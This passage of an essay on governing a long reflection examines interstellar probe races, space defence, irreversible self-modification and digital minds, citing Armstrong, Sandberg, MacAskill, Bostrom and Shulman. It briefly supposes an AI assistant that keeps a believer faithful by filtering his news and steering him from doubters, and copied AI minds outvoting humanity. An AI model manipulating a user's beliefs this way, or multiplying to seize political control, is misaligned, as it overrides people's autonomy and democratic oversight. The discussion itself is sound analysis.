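The distance in this formula depends mostly on the difference in speed, which cannot be large if the first craft is already close to the speed of light. No pursuer can travel faster than a radio signal, for which v₂ = 1 and the distance is v₁Δt / (1 − v₁). The table uses that limit for a delay of ten years. The masses and energies follow from Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions about fusion brakes and launchers.

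| Speed of the probe | Mass at launch | Energy to launch it | Earliest possible catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1c | 0.1 kg | A day's output of a large power station | 1.1 light-years |
| 0.5c | 20 kg | 8 hours of world energy use | 10 light-years |
| 0.8c | 14 tonnes | About 3 years of world energy use | 40 light-years |
| 0.9c | 1,150 tonnes | About 450 years of world energy use | 90 light-years |
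| 0.99c | 1.3 billion tonnes | About 2 billion years of world energy use | 990 light-years |

Launching a probe at 0.1c would take few resources if anyone could make the replicator and the gun, but a fast pursuer could overtake it well before it reached the nearest star, 4.2 light-years away. So a richer society could later undo most of the launches within a small party's means, provided it doesn't wait too long. The distance the pursuer must travel is proportional to its delay in launching. If it left a century after the probe, it might not catch it until the probe was more than 11 light-years out and had possibly reached several stars. If the deliberation took the ten thousand years that MacAskill once suggested, a pursuer at 0.9c would have to travel 72,000 light-years to catch a probe at 0.8c, which is most of the way across the Milky Way.

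Catching the probe may not be enough either. A pursuer that has to stop at the destination needs brakes, so with fusion it would weigh about 84 times as much at 0.9c as the craft it was chasing. One that only had to smash the probe wouldn't need brakes, but it would have to find the probe first. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine probes that fold up while coasting to a cross-section of one square centimetre. A recall signal doesn't need brakes or such precise aim, but it works only if the probe is monitoring for it and carries out the instruction.

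An older argument against leaving early is what Andrew Kennedy called the "wait calculation" in 2006. If ships keep getting faster, a crew that leaves today may arrive centuries after people who left later. A crew that waits t years and then travels a distance D at speed v(t) arrives after t + D/v(t) years. If speeds grow by a fraction g each year, this total is shortest when the journey time, D/v, equals 1/g. With growth of 1% a year, the best time to leave is when the journey would take a hundred years.

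Voyager 1, for example, travels at about 17 kilometres per second and would take some 77,000 years to travel the distance to Alpha Centauri. If speeds grew from that level by 1% a year, a traveller who waited 665 years before leaving would arrive about 765 years from now. Anyone who left much earlier in order to get there first would be overtaken.

Both calculations are right, but they apply to different periods. While ships are slow and improving, even selfish parties have a reason to stay at home, so a framework gets some restraint without having to enforce it. That reason disappears as ships approach the speed of light. A craft travelling at 0.8c reaches a star 4.4 light-years away in 5.5 years. A faster ship could save at most 1.1 years, so nobody who wants to arrive first should wait longer than that for one. If AI compresses centuries of engineering into a decade, the incentive could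 shift from waiting to leaving immediately within one term of the assembly.

### Copying itself and holding on

A probe travelling to Alpha Centauri at 0.8c would arrive more than nine years before a pursuer that left ten years later at 0.9c. How much this head start matters depends on how quickly the probe can copy itself. Freitas's 500-tonne machine would not have finished a single copy by the time the pursuer arrived. A replicator that grew as fast as the Mercury project would have a lead of roughly 10,000 to one.

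From there it could spread quickly. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the replicator lands on an asteroid, builds a local swarm and launches probes at a very large number of stars at once, so almost every star in the galaxy would be only two or three generations of copies from home. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill adds that a probe could build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A first mover could then change its plans after launch, and perhaps an assembly could change them too, if the builders had allowed for that.

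Whether the first arrival can keep a system for good depends on whether defence has the advantage over attack, and there are decent arguments that it does. An attacker a hundred light-years away sees the target as it was a century ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and it waits a further century to learn whether they worked. The defender can make narrow beams and fast projectiles miss by moving its collectors unpredictably, and dust clouds can absorb some of what remains. The defender can also make repairs with local material and sunlight, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space.

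These arguments apply best to a mature settlement with a swarm, a screen of dust and plenty of spare parts. A replicator that landed a year ago has none of these. One 5-kilogram craft at 0.99c carries as much energy as about 650 one-megaton bombs, so a hit would probably destroy a young base. The first decades after an arrival may therefore favour the attacker, and a pursuer nine years behind might still arrive in time.

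History is not much help in judging whether defence will have a lasting advantage. As the Forethought essay points out, castles and trenches favoured defenders only until somebody invented a way round them. MacAskill replies that invention may eventually end, and that whatever balance holds then could last. This is possible, but it means that nobody can know today whether that balance will favour defence.

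A modest defensive advantage is also not enough to make a claim permanent. If defending a system takes a fifth of the resources needed to attack it, a government that controls a thousand systems can still overwhelm a rival with one, provided it is willing to commit enough resources. In general, if attack takes k times the resources of defence, a party can hold out against everyone else combined once its share of all resources reaches 1/(1 + k), which is about 17% for k = 5 and 5% for k = 20. This ignores the difficulty of using distant resources in an attack, which would lower the threshold. A lone probe that claims one star may therefore be less of a threat to later choices than a fleet that claims a tenth of the galaxy.

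Retaking a star system doesn't restore it, though. Bombardment could settle the matter if the assembly objects to which company owns Alpha Centauri. But if the delegates wanted to leave the system wild, they lost that option when the replicator began taking the asteroids apart, whether or not defence is dominant.

### Escaping, policing and burning the commons

Some groups might leave mainly to escape the framework. Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, ask what happens in deep space when police chase criminals or strong groups try to control weak ones. They think the most likely choices are to flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or to expand in every direction and claim as much as possible. A dominant group could also expand first so that nobody else can escape.

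Armstrong and Sandberg had described that third strategy in their earlier paper. A government that wanted to prevent any escape would have to send "police probes" to most of the reachable universe, even if it had no other use for it. The probes could sit there unobtrusively and stop unauthorised changes. Enforcing a ban on irreversible expansion would then require the enforcer to carry out the largest irreversible expansion in history.

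A framework can avoid this only while it can stop launches at the source. That is feasible if everyone lives around one star and fast launches need a swarm that inspectors can see. Stopping launches gets much harder with several independent systems, as Armstrong and Sandberg say about escape in general. So a rule against unlicensed launches would need to be in force before the first self-sufficient settlement around another star.

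In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson raises a different worry about open competition. As Armstrong and Sandberg summarise it, settlers move outward in short hops and gather resources at each stop for the next one. Those who spend everything on speed reach the next system before those who save something for later. After many generations, the people or machines at the frontier are those that use up whatever they find, regardless of what the original settlers wanted.

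Armstrong and Sandberg reply that the hops need not be short. If a probe can coast to a distant target as easily as to a near one, there may be only two steps between the founders and their furthest descendants, which leaves little time for selection to work. Their reply depends on enough probes surviving collisions with dust. At 0.99c, a speck weighing around a trillionth of a kilogram hits as hard as a hand grenade, so they propose sending forty probes to each galaxy in the hope that one arrives. They admit that ten times as much large dust would make it hard to get beyond the nearest galaxies, and that dust is much denser inside the Milky Way than between galaxies.

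Neither answer is good for the assembly. If long jumps work, nobody uses up the shared resources, but the founders' instructions reach almost every star with hardly any chance to drift, which locks them in very thoroughly. If only short hops work, nobody keeps control, including the founders.

### Whether more settled systems mean more danger

One argument concludes that nobody should travel between stars until a government for the whole galaxy is ready, because some disasters might not stay local. This counters the common defense of expansion as insurance against disasters on Earth. The usual example of a disaster that could spread is vacuum decay, a speculative event in which space itself drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Other candidates are hostile self-replicating machines, a malicious superintelligence,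 and "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact.

Each independent civilisation is another chance for such a disaster. If each system has a chance p of setting one off over its whole history, the chance that at least one of N systems does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, catastrophe has a 63% chance with a million systems and is practically certain with a billion.

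The arithmetic is correct, so critics dispute the list of threats. They find few that are both possible and impossible to stop. Hostile replicators could certainly exist, but an advanced civilisation could watch for them and destroy them while they were few. A malicious superintelligence or an alien attack could end everything only if attack beats defence, and the factors that make star systems hard to conquer are reasons to expect that defence has the advantage. "Social collapse" is too vague to count, because a collapse in one system need not spread to the others.

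Vacuum decay is harder to dismiss, since no defence against it is conceivable. But most physicists who think a lower-energy state may exist consider it less likely that any technology could trigger the change than that the state exists. Physics permits many things that nobody could ever build, such as a black hole heavier than the observable universe. A proponent of the argument can fairly reply that many such dangers may still be undiscovered, but that is also a reason to fear large experiments near home.

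The formula also treats the systems as independent. If every settlement ran copies of the same well-tested AI, or had monitors that stopped anyone from trying the forbidden experiments, a billion systems would behave more like one. This seems to be the most practical reply, although it would give the monitors' designer a lot of power over everyone.

This argument is in some tension with the fear of permanent first movers. It assumes that a single bad actor can destroy everything, while that fear assumes that nobody can dislodge a settled owner. Both can be true, because a settlement may be easy to destroy but very hard to capture intact. But evidence that defence is strong in space counts against most of the disasters on the list and supports the fear of permanent first movers. A drafter who uses both arguments should specify which weapons each one is about.

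### Settling early or holding back

Milligan thinks the most compelling reason to leave soon is climate research, a much more ordinary aim than insuring against extinction or reaching galaxies before they drift out of range. The study of other planets has already contributed a lot to climate science. Researchers recognised the greenhouse effect partly through work on Venus, and there is more to learn from the ice on the Moon and Mars. A serious research programme would probably need a good deal of commercial and military infrastructure. This argument supports building laboratories and transport near home, but not launching the company's interstellar probes, whose results would arrive far too late to help with the present climate.

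Schwartz (2020), in *The Need for Forbearance in Space Settlement*, accepts that humanity has an obligation in principle to settle space to survive, but denies that it is urgent. He argues that settlements would not effectively keep the species alive for the foreseeable future, so exploration for science should come first. He also worries that a settlement could wrongfully exploit its residents and their descendants, and he would rule out any settlement that reduced people's freedom to decide whether to have children. Milligan describes how a small colony where pregnancy is difficult might restrict abortion to keep up its numbers, though it could not ban abortion outright without risking more people than its life support could carry.

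The political scientist Daniel Deudney goes further in his 2020 book *Dark Skies*, which Milligan reviews. He fears that weapons in space will make nuclear war more likely and that running space infrastructure will push the world towards a single authoritarian state. He also fears that equipment for deflecting asteroids will make it possible to aim them at Earth, and that a colony on Mars will eventually go to war with Earth. He wants humanity to give up ambitious expansion into space for "at least several centuries", though he would keep satellites that monitor the Earth and verify disarmament.

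Milligan doubts that anyone can predict the long-term outcome so confidently. The machines that could steer an asteroid towards Earth could also steer one away, so the danger might peak and then decline. He also sees no political route to the restraint that Deudney recommends, and thinks that even a risk ten times greater would not create one. That objection is strong against a book addressed to today's governments, but weaker against a framework with a working enforcer, which would have the power to stop a launch that Deudney's proposal lacks.

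But an enforcer of that kind is close to what Deudney fears. Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022) looks for institutional solutions to the dangers Deudney describes, and according to Milligan, Crawford favours a federal world government. Deudney rejects that option as authoritarian. He proposes more narrowly that no single government or corporation should be able to redirect an asteroid. The drafters could treat the first large solar collectors and the first interstellar launcher the same way, by requiring several parties to agree before anyone switches them on. This would keep one company from deciding whether to expand into space, even while the case for or against expansion remains unsettled.

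## Applying the test to radical self-modification

The drafters' list of deferred questions would probably also include how far people may rewrite their own minds. Articles 1 and 2 of the sample draft do not stop a delegate from making herself permanently certain of her religion, because she would be attacking nobody and building no AI. An inspector would also find no launcher or half-dismantled planet. To judge whether she has foreclosed anything, an official would need to know what prevents her from changing back and who else loses if she doesn't.

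### How a change of mind could become permanent

People can already alter their beliefs and preferences, but only clumsily. Forethought's essay on path-dependence mentions new friends, different media, meditation and drugs. Someone who uses these methods remains open to later influences, including ones nobody planned. MacAskill expects future methods to be precise enough for people to choose exactly what they believe and want. Some people might use them to block later influences.

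One way to make a self-modification irreversible is to adopt a preference that protects itself, like the wish to obey a teacher and to keep wanting to. If a doctor later offered to remove both wishes, the follower would refuse even though the treatment would work, because his preferences at that point would make accepting it a betrayal. Ordinary attachments are partly like this, since few parents would take a pill that ended their love for their children. But they can still fade through quarrels, boredom or new experiences, and a thorough modification would prevent that too.

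MacAskill's religious zealot makes a belief immune to evidence, which is different from merely holding it very strongly. By Bayes' rule, the standard account of how to update on evidence,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true / chance if it is false)

Suppose a believer puts the odds at a million to one in favor of her religion being true. She then comes across a series of independent findings, each twice as likely if the religion is false as if it is true. Each finding halves her odds, and after twenty they are about even. If she had instead made herself completely certain, her odds would be infinite, and no number of halvings would make them finite. Her odds would also never move if she learned to see every awkward finding as a test of faith, equally likely whether the religion is true or false.

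MacAskill's other example is a political extremist who adopts an irrevocable preference for one party to show how loyal he is. Offering him a reversible version would not help, because a preference he could undo would be much weaker proof of his loyalty.

A person might also enter a state, such as constant contentment, that nobody in it wishes to leave. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines that Dracula offers to turn you into a vampire. A friend who has already accepted tells you that he is very happy and that you would be too. Paul asks how much weight to give such testimony, since the bite may have changed what vampires want. The same doubt applies to people who say they are glad that a clinic edited their minds. They may be sincere, but they would be glad whether or not their earlier selves had good reason to refuse.

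Paul calls an experience transformative if people cannot know what it is like until they have it, and it changes what they care about. She argues that people therefore cannot decide whether to have one by comparing what their lives would be like with and without it. In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Bykvist (2015) replies that people can often predict how they will respond from evidence about others. He thinks the harder problem is the change in their deepest values. In *Transformative Choices*, Chang denies that the choices Paul describes cause any difficulty for standard theories of rational choice.

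Bykvist's diagnosis is more useful to a drafter. Paul's examples of choices whose results people cannot imagine beforehand include having a child and joining the military, so a framework that forbade all such choices would forbid parenthood. There is a stronger case for restricting changes that remove a person's ability to reconsider.

Someone might make his beliefs permanent without altering his brain. A believer could tell an AI assistant to keep him faithful, and it could filter his news, steer him away from doubters and answer each doubt as soon as he voiced it. If he can dismiss the assistant whenever he likes, the arrangement is formally reversible, but the assistant may be good at keeping him from ever wanting to. This could become possible well before precise brain editing, and a rule that covered only brain editing would not apply to it.

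### Whose options are lost

A hermit who modifies himself so that he can never stop loving chess closes off other lives he might have led, but the assembly can still reach every decision it could have reached before. Under the test for option-foreclosing acts, he therefore needs no permission, unless his later self counts as someone whose options the framework should protect.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". In middle age he does ask.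 Parfit thinks she could reasonably believe that he cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man, who in a sense no longer exists.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this breaks Parfit's own principle that people can plausibly commit only their present selves. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man has given away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that twenty years would have changed the wife too, so by the same reasoning her promise may no longer bind her.

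With precise self-modification, the Russian could make sure that his ideals never faded, so he would not need the document or his wife's promise. Beck's objection would still apply, but it would be harder to notice, because a man with permanent ideals would never complain about what his younger self did to him, as the middle-aged landowner can. The case is stranger if he lives for eight hundred years under convictions he fixed at twenty-five. Parfit holds that commitments weaken as the psychological connections between earlier and later selves weaken, which suggests that the young man's authority over the old one should fade too.

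This is a fairly weak case for stopping the hermit, because people already make irrevocable choices that they later regret. The case is stronger when the person holds power over others. Suppose an assembly of 100 members decides by a two-thirds majority, so any change needs 67 votes. Sixty members favour some change and 40 oppose it. If the 40 modify themselves so that they can never drop their opposition, the supporters cannot get more than 60 votes, and the change cannot pass as long as those 40 keep their seats.

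The last few of the 40 didn't need to modify themselves, because 34 fixed members are enough to block the supporters. The damage starts before the thirty-fourth. Suppose that all 60 supporters stay and need seven converts, and that each opponent who remains open to argument has an independent 20% chance of changing sides before the next vote.

| Opponents who have fixed their views | Opponents still open to argument | Chance that the change passes |
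|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 71% |
| 10 | 30 | 39% |
| 20 | 20 | 9% |
| 30 | 10 | 0.09% |
| 34 or more | 6 or fewer | 0 |

The first 33 members would pass a test that required only that an outcome still be possible. By then, the supporters would have to convert all seven of the remaining opponents, and the chance of that is about 1 in 78,000. The official would need to keep a running total, as with the small steps discussed earlier.

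The default determines what a fixed minority can preserve. If the framework bans space settlement until the assembly votes otherwise, 34 opponents of settlement can keep the ban for ever. If it has no such ban, 34 enthusiasts can block every restriction. Drafters usually choose a two-thirds rule to prevent rash decisions, but here it also lets a faction hold a permanent veto with 34 fixed members, instead of the 50 it would need under a simple majority of 51.

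None of this is permanent if voters can replace the members. Term limits would deal with a stubborn delegate much less intrusively than a rule on self-modification, provided the voters' own views can still change. The danger is greater when members can't be replaced, as when MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind to a computer and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

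The social pressure MacAskill expects could stop the voters from changing their minds too. In a congregation of a thousand where nobody has made their faith permanent, refusing reveals nothing about a member's faith. Once nine hundred have done it, the other hundred look like doubters, and some will go along to keep their friends or jobs.

Readers of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, doubted that minds would settle down like this. One argued that self-modification resembles faster evolution, and that people who make themselves unchangeable will lose to those who can still change. Another pointed out that people get bored and crave novelty, and that transhumanists want very different things from one another. These are good reasons to expect a varied population, but they are less reassuring about the assembly, where a member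 who never learns anything still has one vote, and a third of the members can be enough.

### What implants and medicines can do in 2026

Nobody can yet install a chosen belief. Elon Musk's company Neuralink makes an implant that records brain activity linked to intended movements, which software turns into commands for a computer, as Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The implant is meant to help people with paralysis and remains experimental. In November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, after work with more than 30 participants.

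Deep brain stimulation comes closer to changing a mind. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and a pulse generator sends current through them. According to *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a 2025 review, most patients' personalities do not change, and any changes are usually mild and temporary.

*No going back?*, an article on whether the effects of stimulation are reversible, discusses one striking exception, a man with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator let him move but made him manic and mentally incompetent. He would have to live in a psychiatric ward if the current stayed on, and in a nursing home if it stayed off, because he was then competent but severely disabled. Doctors could switch off the current to let him decide while he was competent, and he chose to have it on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*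 quotes Kraemer's suggestion that he may have felt more like himself with the current on.

The off switch partly answers Paul's vampire problem, because it lets doctors take the person out of a state before asking them about it. They could not do this after surgery that destroys brain tissue. A framework could similarly allow a drastic modification for a limited time, after which the person returns to their earlier state and decides whether to renew the modification.

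But going back is not always easy. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on removing neural implants. A few Parkinson's patients had nearly died after doctors removed their stimulators. A woman with an implant that predicted her seizures felt confused, disoriented and anxious once it was gone. Another woman's stimulator did nothing for her obsessive-compulsive disorder but made her noticeably happier, and she asked to keep it on. She seems to have done nothing wrong, yet hers is a real, if mild, case of someone not wanting to leave a modified state.

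Medicines offer less control over the result. On November 9, 2026, Compass Pathways completed its FDA application for a psilocybin treatment for depression that other drugs have not relieved. *NDA Submission Complete* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that in one of its trials, 39% of participants on the 25 mg dose had a clinically meaningful improvement six weeks into a two-dose course, and that the response lasted at least until week 26. Later that month, Compass and a rival, Usona, were still competing for the first FDA approval of a psychedelic (Parrish, 2026, *Will the first approved psychedelic become a blockbuster?*).

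Psychedelics may also change what people believe about the world. The survey in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* found that users moved away from materialism and towards fatalism and panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature. All of these changes except the one towards fatalism lasted at least six months. But *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* cites a later study that followed people over time and found little or no change. Even if the survey is right, a change in belief that lasts six months is very different from a belief that no evidence can change.

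Uploaded minds are still speculative. MacAskill thinks precise self-modification would be easiest for digital people, because engineers who understood their code could edit it directly. A digital person could perhaps save a copy of themselves before the edit, which would make the change technically easy to reverse, but the edited person might refuse to let anyone restore the copy.

### Freedom over one's own mind

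The assembly can order an enforcer to smash a probe, but if a zealot refuses to be changed back, the assembly could undo the zealot's certainty only by rewriting a person's mind by force. Many delegates who would vote to destroy the probe would never vote for that. A modification can therefore be irreversible in practice because a decent government would not reverse it, which is a reason to set the rules before people change themselves.

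It is also a reason to doubt that the assembly should have any say. In *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defends "morphological freedom", the view that people should have broad discretion over which enhancement technologies they use on themselves. A ban would have other drawbacks, even for someone who cared little about enhancement. If it were too broad, it could prohibit treatments for depression, and if it lasted for centuries, many people would die waiting for permission. To enforce it against private citizens, somebody would have to examine their minds for beliefs that were too secure, and a future dictator would want that power.

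The examiners would also have to decide which convictions it would be worrying to make permanent. Few people today would object if a delegate made her opposition to slavery permanent, but Aristotle might have done the same with his support for it, and with equal confidence. The deliberation exists because people cannot reliably tell which of their own convictions are wrong, as his was.

The opposing argument is that deliberation needs participants who can change their minds when they hear a better argument. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas built much of his theory of democracy on this idea. On this view, the 40 fixed members still vote but no longer deliberate, and the other 60 waste their time arguing with them.

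Habermas's own objection to enhancement, in *The Future of Human Nature*, concerns parents choosing their children's genes, as heritable genome editing might allow. He feared that people designed this way would no longer see themselves as the sole authors of their lives or as the equals of their designers. An adult who edits herself has no such designer, so the objection applies to her only if her later self counts as a different person, as in Parfit's story. That is more plausible if the two selves are eight centuries apart than if they are eight years apart.

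A defender of liberty can also point out that every parliament already has members whom no argument will persuade, and nobody expels them. If a naturally stubborn delegate and a modified one are equally unlikely to change their minds, it seems unfair to restrict only the second. The best reply is that naturally stubborn people are limited in number and eventually die, whereas a faction with the right technology could produce as many unpersuadable people as it needed in the week before a vote.

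A compromise would be to restrict self-modification only for delegates. They could still permanently fix their views on a deferred question, but they would have to give up their seats. Only people who sought office would have to accept any checks. The rule should not cover every kind of self-binding, since a delegate who made herself unable to take bribes would be helping the deliberation.

This would not be enough if a third of the voters permanently fixed their views, because they could keep electing delegates who agreed with them. Taking away their votes would change who deliberates, which is one of the things the test is meant to detect. The drafters could at least forbid employers, churches and parties from making permanent changes of mind a condition of work or membership. That would protect people reluctant to change themselves, but it wouldn't stop those who were eager to.

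## Applying the test to creating successor minds

A faction that cannot find enough people willing to make their views permanent could try to create new minds that hold those views from the start. The sample draft would do little to prevent this. Article 2 covers only an AI able to overpower the enforcer, so a company could run a billion digital minds of ordinary ability without breaking a rule. If those minds can think and feel, the assembly could not remove them as it might remove the company's satellites.

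### Undoing the creation of someone

An official should treat the creation of a new mind as irreversible from the moment somebody starts the program. If the program has moral standing, meaning that its interests matter for its own sake, then deleting it kills someone and confining it to a sealed computer imprisons someone. A decent government would refuse to do either merely because the assembly had come to regret allowing such minds, just as it would refuse to rewrite the zealot by force. An official who asked only whether anyone could reverse the act, and how difficult that would be, would approve almost any new mind, because deleting a program is physically easy.

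Saving copies of digital minds could partly solve this problem. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) recommends that developers store enough information about the most advanced AI systems to rebuild them later, so that future generations could revive them and improve their lives. It suggests that spending about 0.1% of a system's budget on this may be reasonable. If an assembly stopped a mind but kept its complete state, it would be suspending the mind, which seems much less serious than killing it. But a suspension that nobody ever ends is hard to distinguish from death, and whoever kept the stored minds would have obligations to them.

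Duplicates complicate the question. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, but they have left open whether an exact copy is a new person or a second instance of the original. If it is a second instance, deleting it a minute after it starts may be no worse than forgetting a minute, though this justification weakens as the copies' lives diverge.

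Officials may not know whether there is anyone to harm. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. The median respondent in each group thought there was a 60% chance that people would recognise subjective experience in an AI that had it. Delegates could therefore disagree about whether switching off a system was maintenance or killing someone, and its maker could keep it running while they argued.

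### Copies and votes

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the fact that computers can easily copy software. A population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries, as long as the minds earned enough to pay for more hardware. If they became a supermajority, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to run the government, including its welfare payments and property law.

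Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assembly decides its largest questions by a worldwide referendum that requires a two-thirds majority. The voters are 6 billion human adults and any digital mind that reasons as well as they do. A company starts with a thousand copies of one mind that wants to settle the galaxy immediately, then doubles the number of copies every month.

| Month | Copies | Share of all voters | What the copies can do on their own |
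|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 0.02% | Almost nothing |
| 22 | 4.2 billion | 41% | Block any measure |
| 23 | 8.4 billion | 58% | Win any simple majority |
| 24 | 16.8 billion | 74% | Pass any measure |

In month 10, about one voter in 6,000 is a copy, and few people would see a reason to worry. A year later the copies have a veto, and two months after that they can outvote the whole of humanity. It happens sooner if some humans already agree with them. With H human voters, a share s of them in favour, and a required majority q, the measure passes once the number of copies reaches

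C = H × (q − s) / (1 − q)

If 60% of humans favour immediate settlement, 1.2 billion copies are enough, and the company has those by month 21.

The monthly doubling rate is the most doubtful number here, because someone would have to build the computers to run the copies. Even if each doubling took a year, though, the copies would have their veto after 22 years, which is early in most versions of the long reflection. Giving each country one seat, as the 180-seat assembly does, would not do much to prevent this, because software can move to wherever the electorate is smallest.

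Copies reduce everyone's share of money as well as votes. If the 6 billion adults each receive a basic income of $10,000 a year, sharing the same budget equally with the copies in month 24 gives everyone about $2,600. That might be enough for a digital mind to live well but too little for a human.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking what societies would do if humans could reproduce the way digital minds can. If people could pour garden waste into a reactor and take out a baby every few minutes, governments would probably ration births or make parents post a bond to cover each child's needs. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections. One possible change would make people share their vote with their copies.

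Sharing works well for a person in the referendum who makes 999 copies, because the original and each copy get a thousandth of a vote and the total stays at 6 billion. It works less well for the company, which has no vote to share, so its copies would have none. Fifty years later, the copies might have little in common except that they still could not vote because of who made them. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a mind's origin does not affect its moral status, yet they would consider limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to discourage the practice. This is defensible as a deterrent, but it would punish the copies for their maker's offence. If there were a limit on how many minds anyone may start, the assembly would not have to choose between deterring mass production and treating the copies fairly.

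*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways digital minds might outweigh humans. A population of them might do so through sheer numbers, and a single mind might do so by getting far more well-being out of the same resources. A cap on copies would address only the first, because a single mind's needs could, on some moral theories, count for more than a whole country's.

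### Consent chosen in advance

The assembly would learn little by asking the new minds whether they are content with their position, because their makers will have chosen what the minds want. Doctors could switch off the Parkinson's patient's stimulator before asking what he preferred, but a new mind has no earlier self to consult.

Bostrom and Shulman doubt that informed consent is enough to protect even very intelligent AIs. If employers prize compliance, one unusually compliant AI could copy itself into a huge exploited underclass whose members had all agreed to the work. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against creating minds that will probably be unhappy, even if those minds are designed to be glad they exist.

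Habermas's objection to designing children barely applies to an adult who edits herself, but it applies fully to a mind that someone else designed. Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. First, parents can leave their child's genes alone, whereas programmers have no natural default and must give the machine some objective. Second, an engineered child might have buried inclinations that conflict with the engineered ones, while a digital mind could perhaps be free of such conflicts. These are decent replies to the charge that design wrongs the mind, but they do not address the other voters' question of whether a billion ballots reflect a billion judgements or one product team's decision.

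The two authors also suggest protecting humans by creating a supermajority of contented digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and would design later generations to want the same. That might keep humans safe, but it would also be an enormous first move, since a permanent majority would then defend that arrangement against all later arguments, including good ones.

### Consciousness, capability and authority

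People who argue about creating successors may mean quite different acts. A developer might create a mind that may be conscious, create a mind more capable than any person, or give a mind authority over people, and could do any one of these without the others. The philosopher Metzinger (2021) points out in *Artificial Suffering* that there is no conceptual link between intelligence and consciousness, so a fairly stupid machine might suffer intensely. A superintelligence might also feel nothing, and a government could let an unconscious, mediocre system make the final decision on who receives a pension.

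| Act | What people may lose for good | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Creating a mind that may be conscious | A world in which they owe it nothing | Ending or confining someone |
| Creating a mind more capable than people | The power to stop it | Winning a contest against it |
| Giving a mind authority | The habit and skill of governing without it | A vote, for as long as it obeys votes |

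A framework that addressed only one of these would leave the others open. The best-known proposals for a ban each concentrate on one.

### Bans on minds that may be conscious

Metzinger wants a global moratorium until 2050 on all research that aims at or knowingly risks "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in artificial systems. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons. Nobody can calculate this risk, because there is no good theory of consciousness or suffering that applies to machines. Further research could justify ending the moratorium early, extending it, or narrowing it.

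Narrowing looks the most practical of these. Metzinger lists four conditions a system must meet to suffer, including consciousness and a conscious model of itself through which it experiences pain as its own. A design that clearly failed one of the four could be exempt. But he admits that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to produce it, so a strict ban could stop the research people need to decide when to lift the ban.

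The word "knowingly" would also be a problem because it could reward ignorance. Bostrom and Shulman think it is not obvious whether present or near-term AIs are conscious to some degree. A company that agreed with them would arguably be taking a known risk with every large model it trained, while a company that had never considered the question would not. A drafter would have to replace the word with a test that avoided this problem.

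*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound because it rests on a category error. Such an objection would defeat the argument only if it were nearly certain, since the argument requires only a real chance that machines could suffer.

Experts who have thought about the question lean mildly towards a pause in creating digital minds. For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, mostly researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, forecasters and philosophers. The median estimate of the chance that computers with subjective experience will exist was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 50% by 2050. Sixty-five respondents rated a moratorium until 2040 on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good), setting aside whether it could be enforced. The mean rating was 5.1, and only eight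 thought it bad. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider digital minds likely or important.

The participants' main argument for waiting was that it would give society time to prepare, and that little would be lost if AI that feels nothing can do most of the work in the meantime. Some worried that a temporary ban would become permanent. Others feared that computing power would pile up during the pause and that digital minds would then arrive all at once. In the referendum, such a surge would give the company its veto sooner, in month 12 instead of month 22 if it began with a million copies instead of a thousand.

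Measured public support for banning sentient AI depends on who runs the survey and how they ask the question. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis and Ladak, 2024) reports that 69% of American adults supported a ban in 2023. A year later, Dreksler and colleagues found that only 31% of the public favoured a government ban on AI with subjective experience, while 41% opposed one. Yet 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such AI, and 31% disagreed. Of the AI researchers they surveyed, 17% agreed with that statement, 59% disagreed, and two-thirds opposed a government ban.

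AI companies already disagree about whether to study AI welfare. Caviola and Saad report that Anthropic has assessed the welfare of its models, published the results and started a research programme on the subject. Dreksler and colleagues quote Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, calling such research "premature, and frankly dangerous". Bostrom and Shulman argue that current training methods would be extremely unethical if used on humans, though they thought it premature to call for government regulation.

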